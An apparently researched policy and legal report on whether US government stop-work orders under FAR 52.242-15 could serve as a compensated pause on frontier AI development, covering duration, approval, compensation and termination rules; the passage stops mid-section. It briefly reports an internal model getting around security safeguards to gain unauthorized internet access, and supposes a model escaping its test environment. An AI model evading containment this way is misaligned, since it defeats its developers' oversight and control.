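# Stop-Work Orders in Government Contracts as a Paid Pause for AI Developers

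## What is a stop-work order, and why consider one for AI?

A stop-work order is a written order from a US government agency requiring a contractor to halt all or part of the work under a contract for up to 90 days. If the halt increases the contractor's costs or the time needed for the work, the agency must adjust the price, the schedule or both to compensate.

The power comes from a standard contract clause, FAR's *Stop-Work Order* (1989). The clause appears in research contracts as well as contracts for supplies and services. For example, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stop Work Order* reproduces it from the laboratory's own contract. When the Trump administration froze infrastructure and climate money in early 2025, agencies kept issuing stop-work orders to the companies doing the work, according to a lawyer quoted at the time in the trade publication Construction Dive.

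A stop-work order might also let the government pause a frontier AI developer, meaning a company such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. This would be a compensated pause, a temporary halt for which the party that orders it pays some or all of the cost.

### Contracts and the people who can stop them

Federal agencies such as NASA or the Department of Energy buy from private companies through contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for those purchases, and it includes ready-made clauses that agencies copy into their contracts. Each contract has a contracting officer, the official with authority to sign, change, stop and end it. Only that officer can order a halt under the stop-work clause, not the agency scientists and program managers who may work with the company's engineers every day.

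The effect of a halt on the agency's costs depends on the type of contract. In a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on the price at the start. A company that promises software for $10 million receives $10 million whether the work costs it $8 million or $12 million, so it bears the risk of an overrun. In a cost-reimbursement contract, the agency pays the company's permitted costs as they arise, up to an agreed limit and usually with a fee on top. Agencies tend to use this type for research because the work is hard to price in advance.

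The FAR's stop-work clause has separate versions for fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts. Under a fixed-price contract, the government makes up for the halt with a higher price or a later delivery date. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, it can change the estimated cost, the fee, the delivery schedule and any other affected terms. Lawyers call either change an equitable adjustment. In both cases, the extra cost must be allocable, meaning that accounting rules allow the company to charge it to that particular contract. This limit will matter a good deal for AI companies because most of their spending has nothing to do with any federal contract.

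Some federal agreements with technology companies are not governed by the FAR. Congress has allowed the Pentagon, NASA and some other agencies to sign other transaction agreements, which contain only the stop, termination and payment terms that the parties write into them. The Pentagon signed agreements of this kind with OpenAI and other frontier AI developers in 2025, so whether it can order those companies to stop work depends on the wording of each agreement.

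### The government as buyer and as regulator

An agency that issues a stop-work order is acting as a customer. The company gave it the right to do so by signing the contract, and that right covers only the work under that contract.

The government can also act as a regulator, relying on statutes that bind companies whether or not they consented or ever sold the government a product. Regulation can cover a company's whole business and its competitors' businesses, and the government does not normally pay companies for the cost of complying.

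The events of June 2026 show the government acting as a regulator. On June 12, three days after the public release of two Anthropic models, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on how to halt AI systems, recounts the episode. The directive rested on national-security powers and did not depend on Anthropic's consent. OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT 5.6 model at the government's request, but did so under protest.

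*The Law of Stop* also points out that Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed a week before the directive, recognizes the risks of frontier AI but does not name anyone who may order a deployment halted. The order also states that it does not authorize a system of mandatory approval before release. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord six AI companies signed with the White House in September is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight.

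A contractual right to order a stop would fall somewhere between the accord and the export-control directive, because the company could refuse to sign the contract but would have to obey a stop-work order once it had signed.

### Why some people want a way to halt AI development

Much of the demand comes from inside the companies. In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government for tools to slow AI if the need arose. The letter had 1,134 signers at the start (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by August, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The signers' main worry was automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

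The letter did not call for an immediate stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause"; the companies wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar aim for major governments, which is to keep the capacity to restrict further frontier development sufficiently if they come to believe it poses unacceptable risks. The paper's proposed regime would ban training above a set amount of computation, monitor chips and closely track chip production. A contract clause is a much smaller measure, but it also preserves an option, and it costs little until someone uses it.

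By the autumn the heads of the companies were making the case themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that capabilities must advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision.

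Amodei also wants the government to block new models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman similarly think a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also lists Google DeepMind among the companies that asked for strict limits on the same day.

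One of Amodei's proposals is a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A single stop-work order could last that long, and Anthropic's own delay of at least six weeks would also fit within one. But Amodei's pause would follow the completion of a model, whereas an official can issue a stop-work order at any time.

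Any of these companies could slow down alone, and two have to some degree, but a company that does so can lose ground to its competitors. The leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists domestic and global competition, the profit motive and President Trump's resistance among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

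Halting AI development faces serious objections, including from people who want to slow it down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because the benefits of AI are so large. He wants development to continue more slowly. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed even that plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

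The most specific estimate of the American lead over China comes from a forecasting group in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group puts the lead in raw capability at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, since much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms. If that is right, one 90-day order against every leading US company would use up about a quarter of that year. A short halt with a good reason could still be justified despite that loss, but repeated halts would be much harder to defend.

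### What a contract might add

Under a contract, a developer would consent to a stop in advance. OpenAI obeyed the June request while objecting to it, and a company that objects may go to court the next time. A developer that has already negotiated what a stop clause covers and agreed to it would have less to dispute when an order arrives. The drawback is that the clause would bind only the companies that signed, leaving their rivals free to carry on. If only cautious companies accepted it, the clause would fail one of IFP's criteria for good policy in this area, which is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of frontier AI, calls a stop that binds only the first mover a trap.

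A stop-work order would also be quick, because a contracting officer needs no new statute or regulation to issue a written order, and the contractor must comply immediately. How much this matters depends on what the government can already do. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require US companies to slow down with little setup time, though it says some of its proposals may need Congress. If the group is right about existing powers, a contract saves less time than it seems to. However, Executive Order 14,409 does not say who may order a halt, which makes a contract more useful because it at least settles in advance which official decides.

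After 90 days the officer must cancel the order or terminate the work, unless the company agrees to an extension. FAR's *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work* requires any extension to be put in a supplemental agreement. An emergency halt therefore cannot become an indefinite ban. *Who Can Say No?* lists what a supervisor with power to stop a laboratory would need, and the clause provides only some of it. The clause fixes a duration and makes one official responsible, but it sets no standard of evidence for a halt, provides no fast appeal, and does not require anyone to publish the reason. The paper would also let an independent body extend a short emergency stop, whereas the clause leaves any extension to the government and the company that had to stop.

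A stop-work order is unusual in that the government compensates the company for the halt. A company that expects to bear the whole cost has reason to resist the order, and perhaps to keep quiet about a finding that might lead to one. Compensation weakens that motive. It also makes the agency consider the expense before it acts, which offers some protection against careless or spiteful orders. But taxpayers would be compensating a company for pausing work that might be dangerous, and the company may have created the danger. Governments do not usually pay factories to stop polluting. The case for paying is stronger when the halt is a precaution and the company has done nothing wrong.

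### Has anyone proposed it?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal for a paid pause of frontier AI development, or for including a right to pause in the government's contracts with AI developers. The idea is an extrapolation from procurement law.

*Coordinated Pausing* sets out a related scheme, in which a developer pauses certain research whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear of the failure and pause related work, and all of them resume only after adequate precautions are in place. The scheme's five steps include no payment, and no government customer orders the pause.

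The AI Futures Project handles the cost differently. Its simplest option is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve existing models to outside customers. Companies would keep earning revenue, so their customers would cover part of the cost and the Treasury would pay nothing. The group also lists "taxing/subsidizing" among ways to influence the pace, but doesn't work out what a subsidy would look like. Similarly, IFP defines pacing as a conditional policy under which the government gives companies an incentive to move staff and computing power to safety research or to wider use of existing AI if automated research crosses a danger threshold. That incentive could be a payment, but IFP does not propose paying for a halt.

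These schemes target the research and training that make models more capable, while a stop-work order applies to whatever work the government has bought. The idea therefore depends on whether the order would reach that research and training, and whether the government's payments would cover the developer's loss.

Suppose an agency pays a developer to adapt an existing model for its analysts. A stop-work order would halt the adaptation, but the company would continue training its next model with investors' money, because no government contract calls for that training.

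If a contract did cover the training run, the government would owe an adjustment for allocable costs, which might include staff and equipment that the company could not use elsewhere. A developer in a race this close would worry more about losing weeks to its rivals, and it is far from clear that it could charge that loss to the contract.

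## What can an agency order under the standard clause?

Under the FAR's stop-work clause (52.242-15), a contracting officer can order a halt without waiting for a milestone or showing that the contractor has done anything wrong.

*52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (2026) requires the officer to put the order in writing and label it as a stop-work order issued under the clause. A phone call from an official would not be enough, nor would an email suggesting that the company pause work.

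The power to stop only part of the work could be useful in AI contracts. Suppose an agency has hired a developer to adapt a model for intelligence analysts and to test the same model for dangerous capabilities. The contracting officer could stop the adaptation and let the testing continue.

Once the order arrives, the contractor must also take all reasonable steps to limit the costs of the stopped work. *Subpart 42.13*, the FAR's instructions to officials on these orders, advises the officer to describe exactly which work must stop, tell the contractor what to do about subcontracts and new purchases of materials or services, and suggest ways to save money. For an AI developer, new purchases might include rented cloud computing capacity.

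Soon after issuing the order, the officer should discuss it with the contractor and change it if necessary. The contractor could then point out, for example, that abandoning a nearly finished computation would waste more money than completing it.

An agency can't avoid the consequences of a stop by calling it something else. In a case summarized by PubKGroup, which reports on procurement decisions, the Army Corps of Engineers told a construction venture to stop because a competitor had protested the award. When the venture claimed its costs, the Corps replied that it had suspended the work under a different clause and never issued a stop-work order. The board hearing the appeal refused to dismiss the claim on that ground.

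### What happens after 90 days

The 90 days start when the order is delivered. An agency may write a shorter period into the contract, but the FAR has no matching provision for a longer one. If the officer neither cancels the order nor terminates the work in that time, and the contractor has not agreed to an extension, the order expires and the contractor must resume work.

*Stop Work Means Stop Work Until It Doesn't* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) describes a dispute over cargo pallets in which the Air Force lost an argument about the standard stop-work clause in January 2026. The Air Force had hired Wolverine Tube to make the pallets, starting with six samples for testing. The previous supplier protested the award, and the contracting officer used 52.242-15 to order Wolverine to stop work. The protest ended after the Air Force promised corrective action, but the officer did not cancel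 the order, extend it or terminate the contract.

After the 90 days, Wolverine resumed work, buying tooling and ordering a large quantity of materials. More than a year later, the Air Force chose another supplier and terminated Wolverine's contract for convenience, which the government can do even when the contractor is not at fault. It then paid only a small fraction of the costs Wolverine claimed, arguing that the stop-work order had remained in force the whole time.

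The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over defense contracts, disagreed. The order had expired after 90 days, and Wolverine then had to resume work. The Air Force also argued that its officer had meant to cite a different clause, written for bid protests, which has no 90-day limit. The board applied the clause the officer had cited.

Wolverine won only part of its case, because the board left open whether most of its costs were reasonable and chargeable to the contract. The company had restarted work without consulting the contracting officer and had bought far more material than the six samples needed. Inside Government Contracts therefore advises contractors to check with the officer in writing before spending heavily after a stop, even when the order has clearly expired.

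The automatic restart makes sense for pallets, because a supplier should not have to sit idle while an agency forgets about it. It is a poor fit for a safety pause, which would normally last until somebody decided it was safe to resume. If an agency needs 100 days to investigate a dangerous test result, work restarts after day 90 unless the company agrees to wait longer or the agency cancels the work.

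The duty to resume also applies to a developer that wants to stay paused out of caution after the order expires. Unless the agency agreed to a longer pause, the developer would fall behind on its contract.

The clause does not address whether the officer can issue a second order on day 91. But it requires the officer to cancel the order or terminate the work within the order's period, and any extension needs the contractor's consent. A company that received a second order for the same work would have a good argument that the agency was trying to extend the first one without the company's consent.

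Termination would not keep the work stopped either. It ends the government's purchase, but the clause does not prevent the company from continuing the work with its own money.

### Who must approve an order, and for what reasons

The contracting officer signs the order, but someone at a higher level must approve it first. Canceling it requires the same approval. The approval requirement makes a careless order less likely but adds some delay, and the FAR sets no deadline for the approval.

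Officials should generally use a stop-work order only while the government is making a decision, and only if they can't negotiate an agreement to suspend the work. A developer willing to pause could therefore sign such an agreement instead of receiving an order. The order is for cases where there is no time to negotiate or the developer refuses.

An agency that has already decided to end the contract must send a termination notice and may not issue a stop-work order instead. This protects contractors from an agency that wants to delay telling them they will not restart work.

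These rules suit some AI pauses better than others. If a model behaves alarmingly in a test and the agency needs a few weeks to decide whether it still wants the system, the order has a clear purpose. A halt meant only to let work on preventing risks catch up would not be tied to any particular government decision. The word "generally" in the rule allows exceptions, but an official would find this kind of halt harder to justify.

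The FAR also gives examples of why an agency might need to stop work: an "advancement in the state-of-the-art", a breakthrough in production or engineering, or a change in how the agency organizes its programs. The first two are meant for a buyer who learns of better technology and may want to stop work on the old design before paying for more of it, though their wording also seems to fit advances in AI.

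The government was suspending work on its contracts long before the FAR existed. Clarke's *Government-Caused Delays in the Performance of Federal Contracts* describes the *Etlah*, an ironclad warship that the government ordered in July 1863 from a builder named McCord, who was supposed to finish it in eight months. Ironclads were new, and the government kept learning from battle how to improve them, so the contract let it change the design during construction. It suspended the work from time to time while it made changes, and McCord finished almost 18 months late.

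By then the price of labor and materials in St. Louis had risen sharply. The government paid McCord for the higher cost of the parts it had changed, but not for that of the rest of the ship. He sued, and the Court of Claims found that the government had done what the contract allowed. The modern stop-work clause is more generous, since it provides for an adjustment if the stop raises the cost of "any part of this contract".

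There is a fair case that a safety concern about an AI model would count as a valid reason. The words "such as" show that the list only gives examples, and a model that turns out to be much more capable than anyone expected is literally an advance in the state of the art. Safety is also already part of the job for the officials who manage contracts. *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten version of the rules, gives them the duty of making sure that contractors comply with the safety requirements in their contracts.

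However, the clause's examples all concern whether the government still wants what it ordered, and lawyers often read such a list as covering only reasons of the same kind. A concern that the system might be unsafe for the agency to use would probably qualify, because it bears on whether the purchase should go ahead. A concern that the developer's research endangers the public fits the text less well, especially if the product works well.

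Suppose an agency is paying a company for a model to defend the agency's computer networks, and the model breaks out of its test environment. The contracting officer could stop the work while the agency decides whether to trust the system. Suppose instead that the model behaves well, but officials are alarmed by reports that the company has automated much of its AI research. Stopping the network project would not stop that research, and the company could reasonably complain that the agency was using the contract to regulate it.

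The company might have to make that complaint while its work is already stopped, because the clause it signs requires it to comply immediately. The examples appear in the FAR's instructions to officials, and the clause itself does not limit the officer to particular reasons or require the officer to give one. An agency that wanted to avoid the argument could write safety into the contract from the start and describe the test results or incidents that would justify a halt.

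### Which contracts contain the clause

A contracting officer may choose to include the stop-work clause in a contract for supplies, services or research and development if the agency negotiates the contract instead of accepting the lowest sealed bid. A cost-reimbursement contract needs its own version of the clause.

Work on an AI model could easily count as a service or as research, so the subject matter is unlikely to keep the clause out of a contract. A more likely obstacle is that the contracting officer didn't think to include it, because an officer who expects a routine software purchase has little reason to plan for a halt.

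The omission would matter because the government has no general right as a customer to interrupt work it has ordered. Clarke explains that before the *Etlah* case, the Supreme Court had held that once the government signed a contract, it had to cooperate with the contractor and not interfere with the work, or face liability for breach. McCord's contract, unlike those in the earlier cases, reserved a right to make changes.

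When an agency buys something a company already sells to the public, such as a subscription to an existing chatbot, it normally uses a separate set of standard terms, FAR 52.212-4. *Subpart 42.13* neither excludes such commercial purchases from the stop-work clause nor requires the clause in them. An agency that wants the right to order a halt should therefore check that the contract contains the clause.

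A stop-work order would also have less effect in a commercial purchase, because the developer has usually finished the model before the agency subscribes to it. The order could interrupt the agency's service, but there would be no development work to stop.

### Other clauses that stop or delay work

Federal contracts can include several other clauses on stops and delays, which give the contractor different rights. *SWR, Inc* (2014), a contract appeals decision, quotes the clause for bid protests, in which a losing bidder challenges the award of a contract. The rules for the other clauses in this table come from *Subpart 42.13*.

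| Clause | Where agencies use it | How long a stop can last | What the contractor can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-Work Order (52.242-15) | Negotiated contracts for supplies, services or research | 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees | Added cost and time |
| Suspension of Work (52.242-14) | Fixed-price construction and architect-engineer contracts | A reasonable period | Added cost without profit, if the suspension is unreasonable |
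| Government Delay of Work (52.242-17) | Mainly fixed-price contracts for supplies | Gives no power to order a stop | An adjustment for delays that the contracting officer caused |
| Protest After Award (52.233-3) | Contracts that a losing bidder may protest | Until the final decision in the protest | Added cost and time |

The suspension clause is much less generous to contractors than the stop-work clause. A builder can claim for an unreasonable suspension but has to absorb the cost of a reasonable one. If the government wanted an AI developer to share the cost of a pause, this clause would be a useful precedent, because it already divides the cost according to whether the government behaved reasonably. It would be hard to decide what counts as a reasonable time to investigate a model, because nobody has as much experience with halts to AI training as builders and agencies have with construction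 delays.

The delay clause covers cases where an officer holds up the work without ordering a stop, for example by taking months to answer a question. It lets the contractor claim for the delay but does not authorize officials to stop work. An agency that quietly slowed an AI developer by delaying approvals could therefore still face a claim.

The protest clause comes closest to what a safety pause would need. The stop lasts until the final decision in the protest, when the officer must cancel the order or terminate the work, so work doesn't restart merely because the government has been slow. A similar clause for AI could keep the work stopped until an independent evaluator had finished testing the model. But a safety investigation would need someone with the authority and expertise to decide it, whereas a protest already has a tribunal. Without a deadline for that decision, the company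 could wait a very long time.

### Where the clause came from and how the rules are changing

Until 1984, the military and the civilian agencies bought under separate rulebooks. The FAR replaced both in April of that year. Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart 42.13—Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work* (2002) traces the instructions on stop-work orders to September 1983, when the government published the new rules. The wording for cost-reimbursement contracts dates from April 1984. The present version of the main clause dates from August 1989, so the government has used the same text through more than three decades of changes in technology.

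The Trump administration is rewriting the entire FAR. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to simplify it, and the FAR Council, the group of agencies responsible for the FAR, began publishing new text for agencies to use before the formal changes were complete. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, adopted the new Part 42 on November 3, 2025. According to *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 42* (Koses, 2025), the rewrite cut the part from 17 subparts to 13 but kept most of its clauses unchanged. The Department of War switched to the new text on March 16, 2026, under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026).

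The instructions to officials on stop-work orders have mainly been renumbered, and their substance is the same. They moved from Subpart 42.13 to Subpart 42.10, and the rules on reasons and approval moved from section 42.1303 to section 42.1003. An order still needs approval from above the contracting officer, the reasons still refer to breakthroughs and the state of the art, and the clause is still optional. The clause itself is still numbered 52.242-15.

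Both sets of numbers were in use in 2026. In June, the government's online code still showed the old section (eCFR, *42.1303 Stop-work orders*, 2026), although the Pentagon and the General Services Administration had told their staff to follow the new one. The old number is also confusing because the new Subpart 42.13 covers agreements on future pricing rates. Anyone drafting an AI contract would do better to cite the clause number, which has not changed.

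The formal process is still under way. The FAR Council plans to replace the whole FAR through 12 proposed rules and had issued eight by September 18, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The four issued that day did not cover Part 42. One of the other proposals, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* rule on Parts 3 and 49, would change the rules on contract termination, which is one of the two ways an officer can end a stop.

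Under proposals that OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced in June, the government would also reexamine the FAR at least every four years and take public comments. During these reviews, anyone could propose adding safety to the listed reasons for a stop-work order, or letting an order continue until an investigation is complete. An agency doesn't have to wait for a review, because it can negotiate such terms with a developer in an agreement outside the FAR.

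## How much would the contractor be paid?

The government pays only the costs that a stop-work order adds to the stopped contract, and the contractor has to request the money and prove the amount.

### What the contractor has to show

The contractor must first show that the order added cost or time. A developer with enough slack in its schedule to stop for 90 days and still deliver on time at the same cost receives nothing.

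Any added cost must also be allocable to the contract. The salary of an engineer waiting to resume work on an agency's model would normally qualify, but the cost of training the company's next commercial model would not.

The contractor's duty to limit its costs also affects the payment. If a developer could have canceled some rented computing capacity but kept paying for it for three months, the contracting officer would have good grounds to refuse that expense. A minimum charge that the developer could not avoid would be easier to recover.

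Under *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order*, the contractor must assert its right to an adjustment within 30 days after the stoppage ends. The clause does not require full accounts by then, so a letter claiming an adjustment should be enough, with the figures to follow. If the contractor misses the deadline, an officer who thinks the facts justify it may still accept a claim at any time before final payment under the contract, but the contractor cannot count on this.

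### The cost of waiting and restarting

Direct costs are the costs of one particular contract, such as the wages of the people who work on it. During a stop, they include the cost of staff and equipment that the contractor has to keep on standby. Afterwards there may be restart costs, which for an AI developer might mean repeating tests or renting computing capacity again at a higher price.

These costs are fairly easy to trace, but contractors can still fail to prove them. *ASBCA Provides Guidance on Establishing Contractor Standby and Replacement Work Sufficiency* (2020), an article by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a dispute over a Navy building renovation. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals awarded the builder, Alderman, all the overhead it claimed but nothing for the direct cost of standing by.

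An AI developer might have little direct standby cost to claim, because its engineers could move to another project the next day. The company would then charge their salaries to that project and could not also claim them from the agency.

The contractor can also ask for a reasonable profit on the extra cost. The stop-work clause, unlike the suspension clause for builders, does not rule this out. In a cost-reimbursement contract, the profit would be paid as a higher fee. An older stop-work clause for facilities contracts, which the Code of Federal Regulations still contained in 2002, allowed changes to the schedule and the estimated cost but did not mention the fee.

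### Overhead and the Eichleay formula

Overhead causes more argument. A company has to pay its accountants, senior managers, insurers and heating bills whether or not work on a given contract continues. It normally spreads these costs across all its contracts, and the income from each contract covers a share. When the government halts work on one contract, the income from it stops but the overhead continues. Lawyers call the uncovered share "unabsorbed overhead".

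Courts calculate the overhead owed for a delay with the Eichleay formula, named after the contractor in a 1960 case. The formula works out the contract's share of the company's overhead, converts that into a daily amount, and multiplies it by the number of days of delay.

In an example with invented figures, a company bills $40 million under a federal contract that takes 730 days, and $400 million for all its work over the same period. Its total overhead for the period is $73 million, and a stop-work order makes it finish the contract 90 days late.

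| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead allocable to the contract | $40 million ÷ $400 million × $73 million | $7.3 million |
| Daily overhead for the contract | $7.3 million ÷ 730 days | $10,000 |
| Amount the company can claim | $10,000 × 90 days | $900,000 |

The contract brings in 10 percent of this company's revenue, so the government pays 10 percent of its overhead for the 90 days. If a developer earned only 1 percent of its revenue from the contract, the government would pay 1 percent, however much the halt disrupted the rest of the business.

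The "days of delay" are the number of days the company finishes late, which can be far fewer than the days it was stopped. In *West v. All State Boiler, Inc.*, Judge Michel (1998) settled this for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for federal contract disputes. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hired All State to replace the boilers at a Massachusetts hospital for about $1.35 million. On the second day of demolition, the company found what looked like asbestos. The VA suspended the work for 58 days, but All State finished only 22 days late.

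All State wanted overhead for all 58 days of the stop, but the court allowed it for 22. The court reasoned that a contractor plans to cover its overhead with one contract until a certain date and then with the next, so it loses money only if the old contract runs past that date and delays the new one. At $718 a day, All State received $15,796 for overhead. It also received $10,150 in direct costs, which brought its total for the stop to about 2 percent of the contract price.

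In the invented example, a company that made up 60 of the 90 days by working faster would receive $300,000 instead of $900,000. It might also be able to claim the cost of working faster, such as overtime, if the order caused that cost.

All State's case arose under the suspension clause for construction contracts, but companies in other industries make similar claims after stop-work orders. For example, a company that provided IT support to the Army sought both direct costs and home-office overhead in an appeal before Judge D'Alessandris of the Armed Services Board.

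### When a contractor is on standby

A contractor can recover overhead only if it finished late and was on standby, meaning that the government stopped the work for an uncertain length of time and required the contractor to be ready to resume at short notice. A contractor on standby cannot easily take on another job that would cover its overhead.

Judge Michel (2003), in *P.J. Dick Incorporated v. Principi*, explained how to prove this. If the contracting officer has issued a written order that stops all the work for an uncertain time and requires the contractor to stay ready, the contractor needs no further proof of standby. Otherwise it must show that:

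- the delay was substantial and had no definite end;
- it had to be ready to return immediately and at full speed; and
- most or all of the work on the contract had stopped.

P.J. Dick was building an addition to a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor. The government issued more than 400 orders changing the contract, and the company finished 260 days after the original completion date. But it was not on standby, because it had kept working on other parts of the building. Even in its worst period, it billed 47 percent of what it had billed before.

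The company won its overhead claim anyway. During the litigation, the two sides had agreed on a daily rate for any delay that the government had to pay for, and the court held them to it. An AI contract could fix a daily rate from the start and avoid much of this argument.

A stop-work order can put a contractor on standby because the contracting officer may cancel it on any day, and the contractor must then resume work. The government could argue that the 90-day limit makes the delay definite, but that argument is weak if the company had to be ready to return on day 10 or day 40.

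But the officer can avoid the problem by fixing the return date in the order. In the All State case, Michel pointed out that the government is then not liable for overhead, because the contractor can use its resources elsewhere during the stop. Giving the contractor time to remobilize after the stop has a similar effect. An agency could therefore save money by ordering a developer to stop for exactly 60 days, although it would lose the option of calling the developer back early.

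Stopping only part of the work could also reduce the bill. Suppose the agency stops the developer from adapting a model but lets safety testing continue. If the testing is a substantial part of the contract, the developer is probably not on standby, so it would receive no overhead, though it could still claim direct costs.

### Could an AI developer recover its overhead?

Once a contractor has shown that it was on standby, the government can still defeat the claim with evidence that the contractor could have found replacement work. In *Melka Marine Inc v. United States* (1999), the Federal Circuit placed the burden of producing this evidence on the government. If the government meets it, the contractor has to prove that getting enough replacement work was impractical.

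Replacement work is a job that fills the gap left by the stopped contract and covers the same overhead. A company's ordinary business does not count. All State kept bidding for other jobs during its 58-day delay, and the VA argued that this defeated its claim. The court disagreed, because a healthy company usually has several contracts at once and should not have to shut down the others to be paid for a delay to one.

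The government's order must also be the reason the contractor could not find other work. Satellite Electric lost its claim because it had not sent invoices on time, which limited the bonds it needed to bid for new contracts. The weak economy had also made contracts harder to win.

These rules would make it hard for a frontier AI developer to recover its overhead. A boiler company can't easily find and start another eight-week job while its crew waits to return to work at a hospital, but a developer could use its idle chips to serve paying customers, whose fees would help cover the overhead. If the developer had more demand than it could meet, the government would have a good argument that replacement work was available.

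It's less clear how much the developer would be paid if it used the chips and staff to train its own next model. The court in the P.J. Dick case accepted that workers on standby need not sit idle as long as they can return quickly, so moving staff to another project does not by itself end standby. The developer could also argue that an internal training run brings in no immediate revenue, so its overhead went uncovered. The government would answer that the developer suffered no loss, since it put the chips to a use it valued at least as much as the stopped work. The leading cases do not settle the question because they are about builders, who seldom have a project of their own to work on instead.

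The developer would probably move the chips to other work anyway. Leaving them idle for 90 days to protect an overhead claim would make sense only if the claim were worth more than the computing time, which is unlikely when the contract is a small part of the business. The duty to limit costs is another reason to move them.

### Losses the government does not cover

The adjustment covers only the added cost of performing the contract, so the developer would normally receive nothing for missed sales, lost investors or ground lost to a rival. These could easily be its largest losses. Pausing a whole AI company would also cost far more than delaying one federal project.

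Suing for breach of contract might not get the contractor its expected profit, although a company that proves a breach can often seek it. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* (2015) describes a doctrine called constructive termination, which courts use when the government stops work for reasons that turn out to be invalid. They treat the contract as if the agency had terminated it for convenience, which takes away the claim to expected profit.

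It is uncertain whether the FAR's reasons for stop-work orders would cover a halt on safety grounds. Even if a developer convinced a court that the agency had no proper reason to stop the developer's work, it could still recover no more than an ordinary termination settlement.

### If the order ends in termination

If the agency terminates the work for convenience instead of letting it resume, the contractor receives a settlement that includes the reasonable costs of the stop. The contracting officer must allow those costs even if the agency terminates because the contractor failed to perform.

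For a fixed-price contract, *FAR Overhaul* tells officials to pay fairly for the work done and for preparations to do the rest, with a reasonable profit on both. They must not pay the profit the contractor expected on work it never performed, or consequential damages such as business the contractor lost elsewhere. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the fee usually depends on how much of the work the contractor completed.

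The Congressional Research Service traces the government's right to terminate contracts to a dispute after the Civil War, when the Navy no longer needed equipment it had ordered. The Supreme Court held that the government had an inherent right to end such contracts and pay for the work already done. Agencies today have wide discretion over their reasons for terminating, which can include a bad relationship with the contractor.

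The settlement may be less than the company has spent. If the company would have lost money by finishing the contract, the official allows no profit and reduces the payment in proportion to the expected loss. Suppose a developer has agreed to build a system for $10 million, has spent $6 million, and needs another $6 million to finish. The total cost would be $12 million, so the developer recovers ten-twelfths of what it has spent, or $5 million, plus the expense of arranging the settlement. This rule could reduce the payment to a developer that underpriced its work to win government business.

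The settlement, excluding the expense of arranging it, also cannot exceed the contract price minus what the government has already paid or still owes under the contract. A developer with a $10 million contract could not use a termination to recover $100 million in losses across its business.

Overhead becomes harder to calculate if the contractor never started work. In *Nicon, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Clevenger (2003) considered a $1.4 million contract to repair a dormitory at an Air Force base in Florida. A rival protested the award, and the government never told Nicon to begin, even after the protest failed. The government terminated the contract 288 days after awarding it. Nicon received $184,757 for its direct costs and the related overhead and profit, but the contracting officer refused another $387,513 for unabsorbed overhead.

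The court agreed that the Eichleay formula did not apply, because Nicon had no billings or days of performance to put into it. But the court sent the case back to see whether another fair method was available. Nicon would still have to show that it had been on standby and had not taken replacement work. An AI developer whose contract was stopped before it began would face the same difficulty.

The prospect of termination gives the officer some leverage as day 90 approaches, because a developer that refuses to extend the pause may lose the rest of the contract and the profit it expected. That may not be much of a threat to a company with plenty of other customers.

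### How to dispute the amount

If negotiations over the money fail, the contractor can use the procedure in the Contract Disputes Act. *Tools of the Trade* (2025), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes the steps. The contractor first sends the contracting officer a claim, a written demand that states a specific sum and the basis for it. It has six years to do so, although the stop-work clause requires it to assert its right much sooner. For a claim above $100,000, it must also certify that it is acting in good faith and that its supporting data are accurate and complete to the best of its knowledge.

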